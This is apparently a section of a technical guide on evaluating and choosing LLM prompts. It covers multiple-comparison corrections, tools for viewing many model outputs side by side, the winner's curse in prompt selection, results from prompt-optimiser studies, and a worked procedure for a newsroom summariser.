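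Testing that increase on the same summaries would only confirm it, because the search selected it for being large in those summaries. On new articles, its expected value is zero. The team could therefore search for differences in 500 articles and test them on the other 500. If the search produces ten proposed differences, Holm's method requires a p-value below 0.5% for the strongest one. Without the split, a correction for all 61,500 features would require a p-value below about 0.00008%, which many real differences would not meet.

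New summaries of the old articles would expose a difference that came from random variation in the summaries, but not one that depended on which articles were in the first half, so the check needs new articles. Even new articles don't remove the judge's errors. A judge that mistakes short sentences for a cold tone will do so in both halves, so the editors should read some of the pairs behind any difference that might decide the choice of prompt.

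The team can measure its method's false-alarm rate by running the whole procedure, including the test on the remaining articles, as an A/A test.

Some features, once discovered, can be measured without a judge. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the Gemini result by searching the responses for table formatting, which rose from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses between the two versions. The judge had detected a difference in table use on 11.4% of the test messages, fairly close to that 13.2-point increase.

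A search can also miss differences that affect only rare inputs, such as the 20 trial reports. About two-thirds of the time, VibeCheck's first sample of 20 articles would include none of them. The team can search the trial reports separately, but if it uses all 20, it will need to collect new ones to test what it finds.

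## Showing people many outputs at once

Suppose the news team tries two more prompts, A and B, on 100 articles, and both give summaries that average exactly 70 words.

| Length of summary | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0 | 49 |
| 65 words | 50 | 0 |
| 75 words | 50 | 0 |
| 80 words | 0 | 49 |
| 315 words | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |

Prompt A's summaries are all close to the average length. Prompt B produces equal numbers of short and long summaries, and in two cases the model copies much of the article. The standard deviations, 5 words for A and 38 for B, show that B varies more but not why. Without the two failures, B's standard deviation would be 15 words.

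A bar chart of the lengths would show all of this immediately, because length is a number. Wording is harder to chart because text has no agreed unit of variation. One researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues had generated stories with different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether to call them similar. Anyone designing a display of many outputs therefore has to choose what to compare, such as words, sentences, topics or whole texts.

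The best choice also depends on where the outputs come from. Fifty summaries of one court ruling contain mostly the same names and facts, so software can line them up and show where they diverge, which is useful for seeing how stable a prompt's outputs are. Summaries of fifty different articles are needed to see how the prompt works across a collection, but they differ mainly because the articles do, so lining them up reveals little except habits such as a stock opening.

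### Tables that keep the whole text

ChainForge, an open-source tool from 2023, runs every combination of prompt, input and model the user specifies and puts the responses in a table. The news team could have a column for each prompt and a row for each article, with any repeats listed together. Because the table keeps every response separate, an editor can notice any kind of fault. But two prompts on 1,000 articles produce about 140,000 words of summaries, which would take nearly ten hours to read at 240 words a minute. Release 0.3.4 improved the table and made the tool faster with more than about 1,000 responses, but editors would still have just as much to read.

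Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Comparator*, added summaries to such a table. They had found that teams at a large technology company kept their results in spreadsheets, which are poorly suited to long texts, and had to switch to other tools to calculate averages. In LLM Comparator, each row has one input, the responses from two models, and an LLM judge's score for which is better. Charts beside the table answer three questions:

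- **When is one model better?** A histogram shows the spread of the scores, and a bar chart shows how often each model wins in each category of input.
- **Why does the judge prefer it?** Software groups the judge's reasons into themes, such as "is more concise", and counts how often each theme favours each model.
- **How do the texts differ?** The tool lists phrases that are much more common in one model's responses. In one example, "Here's an example" appeared 150 times on one side and three times on the other. Users can also add their own measurements, such as a word count.

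Users can click on a chart to filter the table and read the texts behind a pattern. In a study with six Google employees, one participant noticed a category with an unusually high win rate and saw that many of the judge's reasons concerned conciseness. The participant then added a word count and found that some responses were far too short. Another participant hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them, a quick way to check a judge. The study didn't compare the display with another tool, so it shows how people use the display but not whether they reach better conclusions with it.

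The two columns could also hold the outputs of two prompts. But each row has only one response per column, so the table can't show whether a difference on one article would appear again in another run. Development of PAIR's *LLM Comparator* seems to have stopped, since a copy of its code page lists the project as archived and read-only since February 2026.

### Highlighting what outputs share

*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes et al., 2024) presents displays designed for tens to hundreds of outputs, a range the paper calls the "mesoscale". The researchers first interviewed eight people who worked with language models. All eight read outputs by hand, including a start-up founder who had printed out a thousand and read them all.

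Their interface, built on ChainForge, keeps every word on the screen and adds colour. One view highlights long strings of text that several outputs share. Another highlights the five words that most distinguish each output from the rest. The third, positional diction clustering, looks for sentences that play the same part in different outputs:

1. Each sentence starts in a group of its own.
2. Software compares every pair of sentences by the share of words they have in common.
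3. Starting with the most similar pair, it merges their groups if the sentences are similar enough in wording and in position within the output. At least 70% of the sentences in the merged group must also come from different outputs.
4. It gives each group a colour. Alternatively, it lists the sentences of each group under one another and greys out repeated words, so that only the differences stand out.

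Grouping similar sentences from 20 summaries of the same court ruling might put all the sentences that report the verdict together. An editor could then check the verdict in all 20 summaries without searching for it, and a sentence that fits no group might well be an invented detail.

Gero and colleagues compared the interface with a plain list that users could group by model or prompt, in a study of 24 graduate students. When the students chose and edited one of nine rewritten emails, the interface did not significantly affect their success or speed. When they compared 25 responses from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4, they listed significantly more differences with the new interface. They also spent longer using it (9.7 minutes versus 8.8), and people who spent more time tended to list more differences. The researchers suggest that the interface may have helped partly by keeping people engaged.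 Counting the differences students listed also provides weaker evidence than a test with known answers.

In a separate set of case studies, a journalist looked at 50 responses and found that her prompt had failed once. She would probably have missed the failure if she had looked at only ten. It mattered because she wanted to build the prompt into a web application, where an incorrect output would break later steps.

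The highlighting was less useful when outputs varied too much or too little. A writer who generated poems and stories got no coloured sentences, while in other cases so much text was coloured that the groups were hard to distinguish. Summaries of different articles would probably also vary too much for the highlighting to help, but the grid would still work for them, with articles as rows and prompts as columns.

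### Replacing text with topics and styles

A newer design shows more outputs at once by hiding their text until the user opens it. In *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison*, Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) draw a heatmap for each prompt or model, with one column per response and one row per feature. The features are topics, writing styles derived from grammar, and formatting marks such as bullets. A cell's shade shows how strongly the feature is present, and clicking the cell opens the response. Software finds the topics and styles in all the responses together, so every heatmap has the same rows.

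The researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, one philosophy question 100 times at each of three levels of politeness. The heatmaps showed that the model consistently refused the rude version, sometimes refused the neutral one and consistently answered the polite one. Averaging the number of topics per response would have hidden the refusals. The test covered only one question, though, and a much larger model might well answer all three versions.

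They also used the design on many inputs, with 25 requests for advice and three responses to each from six models. One cell showed that a model had drawn a decision flowchart in a code block, a format meant for programs.

On the news team's articles, the topic rows would mostly separate football from court cases, so the style and format rows would be more useful for comparing prompts. Alnouri and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps become hard to use with many responses. Users can average the columns, but averaging hides the spread that the heatmap is supposed to show. The work includes no user study.

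Other designs show even less of the text. Awesum's comparison plot reduces each summary to a dot, and the map in Evalet, a tool by Kim and colleagues, groups short passages by function.

### Merging outputs into a graph

Reif and colleagues built GROVE, which merges many outputs into one diagram of connected words. For a set of summaries of one article, it works as follows:

1. **Split.** Software splits each summary into words and links them in order, so that each summary is a chain. Users can choose phrases or sentences instead of words.
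2. **Merge.** It compares words across summaries and merges those that are identical or close in meaning.
3. **Simplify.** It combines any run of words without branches into a single label.
4. **Draw.** It draws each summary as one continuous line through the diagram, from left to right. Words that occur in more summaries are larger.

In the second step, an embedding model rates how similar two words are, and the software subtracts a penalty for their distance:

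$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} - \frac{|\text{position}_1 - \text{position}_2|}{20}$$

The software merges two words if their score is above 0.5, unless this would create a loop. For example, if "fined" and "penalised" have a similarity of 0.8, they score 0.7 and merge when they are two places apart, but score 0.4 and stay separate when they are eight places apart. For very common words such as "the", the software compares the neighbouring words instead. Users can change the threshold with a slider.

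The continuous lines keep readers from combining parts of different summaries. For example, one summary might begin "The court fined the company for fraud" and another "A judge fined the company on Tuesday". Their paths meet at "fined the company" and then separate. Without the lines, a reader could read "A judge fined the company for fraud", which appears in neither summary.

GROVE quickly shows what typical outputs look like. When Reif and colleagues asked a model for short biographies of made-up historical figures, most of the characters were called Elara. They also compared one-sentence summaries of three US presidencies in a single graph, with a colour for each. The summaries for Obama and Trump shared the phrase "presidency was marked by", while those for Taft varied more. GROVE can show outputs from more than one input, but only if there are few inputs and the outputs have a similar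 structure.

| Design | What it compares | What happens to the text | Repeats for one input | One output for each of many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainForge | Whole outputs | All visible | Yes | Yes |
| LLM Comparator | Pairs of outputs | All visible, with summaries beside it | No | Yes |
| Gero and colleagues | Words, phrases and sentences | All visible, with colour or regrouped | Yes | Yes, but with fewer matches |
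| Alnouri and colleagues | Topics, styles and formats | Opens on a click | Yes | Yes, but the inputs affect the topics |
| GROVE | Words, phrases or sentences | Merged, with a linked list of the originals | Yes | Only a few similar inputs |

### Three experiments on graphs and lists

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain scrolling list in three online experiments. Participants played the role of game designers and looked at short descriptions of fantasy monsters and places. Each person used one display for monsters and the other for places, in varying order.

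In the first experiment, participants saw two sets of outputs from the same prompt, generated at temperatures that differed by 0.1, and judged which set was more diverse. They made as many of these judgments as they could in three minutes per display. In the second, they saw 20 outputs from one prompt and answered questions such as which name was most common and roughly what share of outputs mentioned a certain trait. In the third, they saw 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts and answered questions such as which prompt's outputs mentioned a place more often, or which prompt had probably produced a given sentence.

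| Task | Participants (analysed) | More accurate display | Lead in accuracy (95% interval) | Time with the graph | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare diversity | 47 (36) | Graph | 12 points (3 to 21) | 10.9 seconds less per question | Strongly for the graph |
| Understand one set | 44 (26) | List | 5.7 points (1.5 to 9.8) | About 1 minute more | Split between strong views for each |
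| Find specific differences | 40 (40) | List | 10 points (4 to 16) | About 58 seconds more | Spread fairly evenly |

All three differences in accuracy were statistically significant, but none of the differences in time were, though the first came close (p = 0.052).

The first result has a weakness in its answer key. Reif and colleagues counted the set generated at the higher temperature as the more diverse one, but with a temperature gap of only 0.1, that set could easily have been the less diverse. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been right. This probably added noise to the results for both displays rather than favouring the graph.

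The second result is less certain because 18 of the 44 participants ran out of time on one display and were left out. If they were also the people who struggled most with that display, the comparison based on the remaining 26 may be misleading. Nobody was left out of the third experiment, and the list's lead there was larger.

In all three experiments, participants thought the graph was better for understanding the range of outputs, even though they answered more questions correctly with the list in two of them. About 80% liked the idea of combining the two displays. GROVE already combines them, but the experiments tested them only separately.

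Several of the questions on which the list did better can be answered without a display. A short program can count how often a name or phrase appears in any number of outputs, without errors. A person is more useful for noticing that a name is worth counting, but none of the experiments tested this ability directly.

The graph is also useful only for a narrow range of outputs. It works well for translations of one sentence, which separate and rejoin at clear points. For stories about Seattle generated at temperature 1, it was an unreadable tangle that showed only that the stories were very different. The graph also gets more crowded as outputs are added, whereas a histogram gets smoother. It would suit twenty one-sentence summaries of the same article, but not 1,000 summaries of different articles.

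The news team could therefore start with a table of all 1,000 articles, filtered by category or sorted by a measurement such as length. If a summary looks wrong, the team can rerun the prompt on that article 20 times and use a graph or aligned sentences to see whether the fault recurs.

### How seeing several outputs affects trust

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether people trust a model less when they see ten answers to a question instead of one. Each of the 19 participants, all recruited at a university, considered one question, first on their own and then with three displays in varying order: a single GPT-4 response, ten responses, and ten responses with similar sentences marked in colour.

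The displays had no statistically significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the model seemed, though the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. Reif and colleagues cite the study as showing that a single response fosters undue trust, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

The interviews suggest the effect depends on whether the responses agree. One participant, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who saw the same main answer ten times to a question about Jupiter and Saturn, inferred that the model was drawing on a reliable source. But a few people found varied responses more knowledgeable or more human.

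Outputs can agree and still be wrong. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which of three girls has an elder brother. In one set of ten responses, eight began by naming Keira, although she is described as the oldest child in her family. Current models would rarely fail this puzzle, but they can still make the same error across many responses. Even if all 20 summaries of a trial report give the same verdict, an editor still has to check it against the report.

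There is better evidence that visible contradictions make people more careful. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the 308 participants in their experiment relied less on incorrect answers when the accompanying explanations were inconsistent. The contradictions were within explanations rather than between repeated outputs, so the result supports the idea behind showing several outputs but doesn't test the practice itself.

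## Choosing and revising prompts without fitting them to the test set

Once the news team has measured several prompts, choosing the one with the highest score is often reasonable, but that score will usually overstate how good the prompt is. A prompt can come first because it is good or because it was lucky with these articles and these random draws, and picking the top score favours both quality and luck.

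Suppose the team writes 20 equally good prompts and measures each one's pass rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the errors are independent. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will look about 7.5 points better than it is. This selection bias, also called the winner's curse, grows with the number of candidates.

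| Equally good prompts | Average overestimate of the best one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 10.0 points |

Choosing the top prompt still helps if the prompts differ in quality. If their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer of 20 will score about 9.3 points above the average prompt but will truly be about 3.4 points better. Testing every prompt on the same articles also reduces the bias, because an easy set of articles raises all the scores together. If half of the error variance is shared, the 7.5-point bias falls to 5.3 points.

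Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much of a reported gain could be due to chance. They compared a starting prompt for detecting toxic comments with 36 alternatives. Most of these came from automatic optimisers, which use a language model to propose new wordings and keep those that score well. Each prompt was scored by its lowest accuracy across eight groups of comments. The best alternative scored 1.9 points higher than the starting prompt.

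To estimate the gain that chance alone would produce, they resampled the test comments 4,000 times. In each resample, they subtracted every prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest gain that remained. The average was 2.7 points, more than the winning prompt's observed gain. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 by chance. That gain is probably real, because only about 1.4% of the resamples produced one at least as large.

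Scoring a prompt by its worst group can also understate an improvement. In a test with six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the weakest language, by 6.1 points. German then became the weakest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points.

### Revising on the same articles

Revising a prompt repeatedly has the same effect as testing many prompts at once. If the team revises its prompt 20 times, tests each version on the same 100 articles and keeps the best, it has selected from 20 candidates. Reading the failures can make the bias worse, because an instruction that fixes one odd article may not help with any others.

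Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, ran an optimiser on five benchmarks, with the data split into three parts. The optimiser learned from one part, used a validation set to choose a prompt, and had no access to the test set. In the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation set and 5.2 points on the test set. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of these runs, but test accuracy fell in three of those 12.

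In one of those three, on recognising hearsay evidence, the new prompt gained 12 points on the validation set but lost 2 on the test set. The validation set had only 25 questions, so the gain was a net three questions. On the 49 test questions, the new prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine. In a separate experiment, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave the optimiser the test questions as feedback, and accuracy was 95.3% instead of 73.4%.

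Prompts often improve scores less on fresh inputs than on the inputs used to choose them, but the smaller gains are often still worthwhile. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search raised the score on a reasoning task from 0.40 to 0.80 on the development set and from 0.20 to 0.50 on the test set. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen using 24 tasks raised the score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the original 24 tasks was larger, which the paper attributes to selection on a small sample with a noisy LLM judge.

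### What each safeguard repairs

A **held-out test set** consists of inputs that nobody has used to write or choose a prompt. It gives an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen prompt performs, but it can't improve the choice. If the validation set was too small to identify the best prompt, the team may have chosen a mediocre one, and the test will only estimate how well that prompt performs. If the team revises the prompt after seeing the test result, the test set becomes another validation set.

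Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use one pool of inputs both to choose prompts and to score them. They split the pool in half ten times. Each time, they use one half to set the weight of each shortlisted prompt and the other half to supply the scores. The winner's ordinary score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value for this method, depending on the subject and the search method.

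Most of that gap probably isn't selection bias. The reference gives a prompt scoring ten points higher only about 11% more weight, so it is close to the average of the whole shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues compared the winner's score with a fresh-data target for the rule that selected it, the average error was only 0.22 points. The winner's curse can be small in practice, so its size is worth estimating before adopting a complicated remedy.

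A **correction for multiple comparisons**, such as Holm's method, works the same way for many prompts as for many features. It makes a false winner less likely, but the winner's estimated gain is still too large.

Fixing the rule in advance prevents the team from changing the metric, the category of article or the required gain to suit the results. Marchenko and Somov wrote down 18 predictions before their follow-up studies. Five held, four held in part and nine failed. They note that recalculating one threshold afterwards would have turned a failed prediction into a success.

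### How often optimisers beat the starting prompt

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested three optimisers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, with Claude Haiku 4.5. The score on fresh inputs did not rise in 17 of 54 runs. Thirteen of these were on a test of following instructions, where the starting prompt already scored 90.8%. On two question-answering tasks, exact matches with the right answer rose from 19% to between 41% and 54% on one, and from 35% to more than 70% on the other. The size of the gain seems to have depended mostly on how much room for improvement the starting prompt left.

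Han and Kim had also decided in advance how to count violations of requirements such as citing only paragraphs that exist. By that count, violations of the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 points on the first question-answering task. But the optimised prompts led the model to reason at length before answering, and a limit of 200 tokens cut off 14% to 47% of the responses before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the extra violations disappeared and accuracy rose further. Deciding how to count in advance kept the researchers from choosing a convenient definition, but they still had to look at the outputs to understand the result.

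Other results are less favourable. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 141 optimisation runs on chess puzzles with eight models. Most models improved with at least one optimiser, but two of the optimisers, MIPROv2 and BFS, did worse than the starting prompt more often than not. The significance tests don't correct for trying several optimisers on each model, so improving with at least one is a lenient standard. Han and Kim cite a study of prompts for LLM judges with several criteria, in which optimisation brought no improvement in 6 of 10 configurations.

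A real gain may apply to only one model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly helped the initially weakest group with Gemma 3 12B. None of the four gains appeared with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts significantly harmed performance on at least one of those models. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that an optimised prompt's advantage on one benchmark often fails to transfer to another.

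### Improvements with side effects

Prompt improvements that people write themselves need the same checks. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general advice to simple prompts and tested two small models on 30 cases per task. One task was to extract information in a strict format, and another was to answer questions from supplied passages and cite them. The table shows how many cases passed every check.

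| Model and task | Simple prompt | With generic rules | With the full "improved" system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 |

The same rules raised Qwen's extraction score by 18 cases and lowered its score for cited answers by 17, from 26 to 9. By McNemar's test, that fall is significant however the individual cases changed, even after correcting for all 24 comparisons in the study. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 can't be significant on its own.

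These calculations treat the cases as independent, but Commey generated many of them from templates. He also warns that he ran each case only once, that he wrote the prompts, tasks and checks himself, and that larger models may react differently. He checked cited answers for citation marks and expected words, which can't show whether the passages supported the answers.

A prompt can also improve for a reason its author would reject. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, examined a successful prompt for puzzles about who is lying. Tests of each of its eight main sections showed that the third one mattered. That section contained the false claim that the puzzles always have definite answers, when the right answer for some characters is "unknown".

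The researchers traced the instruction to a mistake by a language model acting as critic, which had marked "unknown" as wrong in a puzzle where one character's honesty could not be determined. The optimiser turned this mistake into a general rule, which raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't expose the fault, since "unknown" is just as rarely correct there. Similarly, telling the news summariser to state the verdict in every trial report might raise the pass rate if most of the trials have ended, but lead it to invent verdicts for the rest.

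Melcer and colleagues also gave the optimiser wrong answers to learn from, and accuracy did not fall significantly. They suggest that the resulting prompts mostly encourage general habits, such as reasoning step by step, rather than passing on information from particular questions. The evidence is weaker for the runs that used a validation set. With only five runs per setting, each test had a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. Ten passes through the same 30 training questions produced no sign of overfitting either.

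### Can a prompt memorise its test inputs?

In principle, a prompt can fit its sample perfectly and fail everywhere else. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove this for prompts of *L* tokens, a sample of *N* inputs with known answers and a vocabulary of *T* tokens, if

$$L \ge \frac{N(2-\ln\varepsilon)}{\ln T}$$

Under this condition, there is a language model and a distribution of inputs for which, with probability at least 1 − *ε*, some prompt of length *L* has a success rate on the sample that differs from its success rate on the whole distribution by at least 1 − *ε*. With 100 inputs, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and *ε* = 0.1, a 38-token prompt is long enough for a gap of 90 percentage points.

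The proof assumes that the inputs are drawn independently, and success means that the model gives the known answer a high enough probability. The proof uses a model constructed so that each prompt works like an answer key for one particular sample. The theorem doesn't show that any real model behaves like this, or that an optimiser would find such a prompt.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the gap must be small when the sample is large enough relative to the prompt's length. Because that guarantee covers every possible prompt of a given length at once, it requires a very large sample. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points for prompts of up to 100 tokens would take about 945,000 inputs. For a single prompt chosen before the test, 1,000 fresh inputs are enough to give a margin of about three points.

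### Estimating many prompts from a few outputs

With 100 prompts and 1,000 articles, a full comparison needs 100,000 summaries. PromptEval, a method from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), generates a small fraction of them and predicts the other results. In its simplest form, it assumes that the chance of a pass depends only on the strength *θ_i* of the prompt and the difficulty *β_j* of the input:

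$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

This is the Rasch model from educational testing, where *θ* is a student's ability and *β* is a question's difficulty. The method has three steps:

1. Spread the tests evenly, by repeatedly taking a prompt with the fewest results so far and pairing it with an input that has the fewest.
2. Estimate all the strengths and difficulties from the observed passes and failures.
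3. Score each prompt by combining its actual results with the predicted results for the inputs it hasn't tried.

A budget of 2,000 summaries would give each prompt 20 articles. Suppose one prompt passes on 15 of its 20, but the other prompts' results suggest that these articles were easy, and the model predicts a 66% pass rate on the remaining 980. The prompt's estimated pass rate over all 1,000 articles is then 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 66%, or about 66%.

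Polo and colleagues used a budget of this relative size, equal to two full single-prompt tests, to estimate the spread of scores across 100 prompts on a large exam benchmark. Their method, PromptEval, is meant to describe that spread, such as its median or top 5%, and doesn't remove selection bias from the best score. It also assumes that if one prompt is more likely than another to pass on one article, it is more likely to pass on every article. A prompt that handles match reports well but trial reports badly breaks this assumption. The news team could sensibly use PromptEval to discard weak prompts, then compare the rest in full.

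### Averaging instead of choosing

When the output is a number, a team can average the outputs from several prompts instead of choosing one prompt. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), six models rated the research quality of 2,780 journal articles with 58 similar prompts. The study measured how well the ratings matched one researcher's ranking of the articles. For every model except Gemma 3, the average rating across all 58 prompts matched the ranking better than the ratings from any single prompt. With Llama 4 Scout, single prompts gave correlations from 0.03 to 0.40, and the average gave 0.45.

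This comparison favours averaging because, for these five models, the average used 58 runs per article and each single prompt had only one. Some of the gain may come from repeats rather than from different wordings. The Gemma 3 test was fairer because each side had ten runs. Mixing equivalent wordings beat the best single wording in 11 of 15 complete sets, but usually by a small margin. The best prompts for Gemma 3 also tended to be the worst for a small ChatGPT model, which is another reason not to rely on a single prompt.

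Averaging can help with the news team's LLM judge scores, as it did in Messing's tests, but the team can't average two summaries, so it still has to choose a summary prompt.

### A worked procedure for the news summariser

The numbers below are invented, with the same variances as in the earlier example with 200 articles.

1. The editors write down the rule. A summary passes if it has 50 to 80 words and makes no claim that the article doesn't support. They will switch prompts if the new one gains at least three points on the test, the 95% interval lies above zero, and trial reports don't get worse.

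2. The team divides the 1,000 articles at random within each category: 100 for drafting, 300 for validation and 600 for the test. All the reports on one story go into the same part. Because trial reports are rare and risky, the team collects 60 more from the archive for a separate test.

3. Using only the drafting articles, the editors read summaries, run the current prompt twice to see how much the results vary, and write eight new prompts. They check that the script counts words correctly and that no length limit cuts summaries off.

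4. The team runs all nine prompts on the validation articles, alternating between them in one session. A program checks the length and an LLM judge checks the claims. The standard error of each paired difference is about 3.3 points. If the new prompts were no better than the current one, the best of the eight would still gain about 3.3 points on average. The actual winner gains 11, so it goes forward.

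5. The team runs the current prompt and the winner on the 600 test articles, with three repeats each. The judge finds a gain of nine points.

6. For 200 randomly chosen test articles, the editors label one summary from each prompt without knowing which is which. They find that the judge has overrated the new prompt's advantage by one point, so the corrected gain is eight. If the judge is wrong about 5% of summaries, the standard error is about 2.6 points, and most of that comes from the limited number of human labels. The interval is roughly 3 to 13 points.

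7. The editors read the summaries of the 60 trial reports themselves. The current prompt fails on 24 and the new one on 21.

The new prompt meets all three conditions, so the team adopts it. But it still fails on more than a third of trial reports, so the editors continue to write those summaries by hand. If the team later revises the prompt to fix this, they will need to test it on new trial reports.
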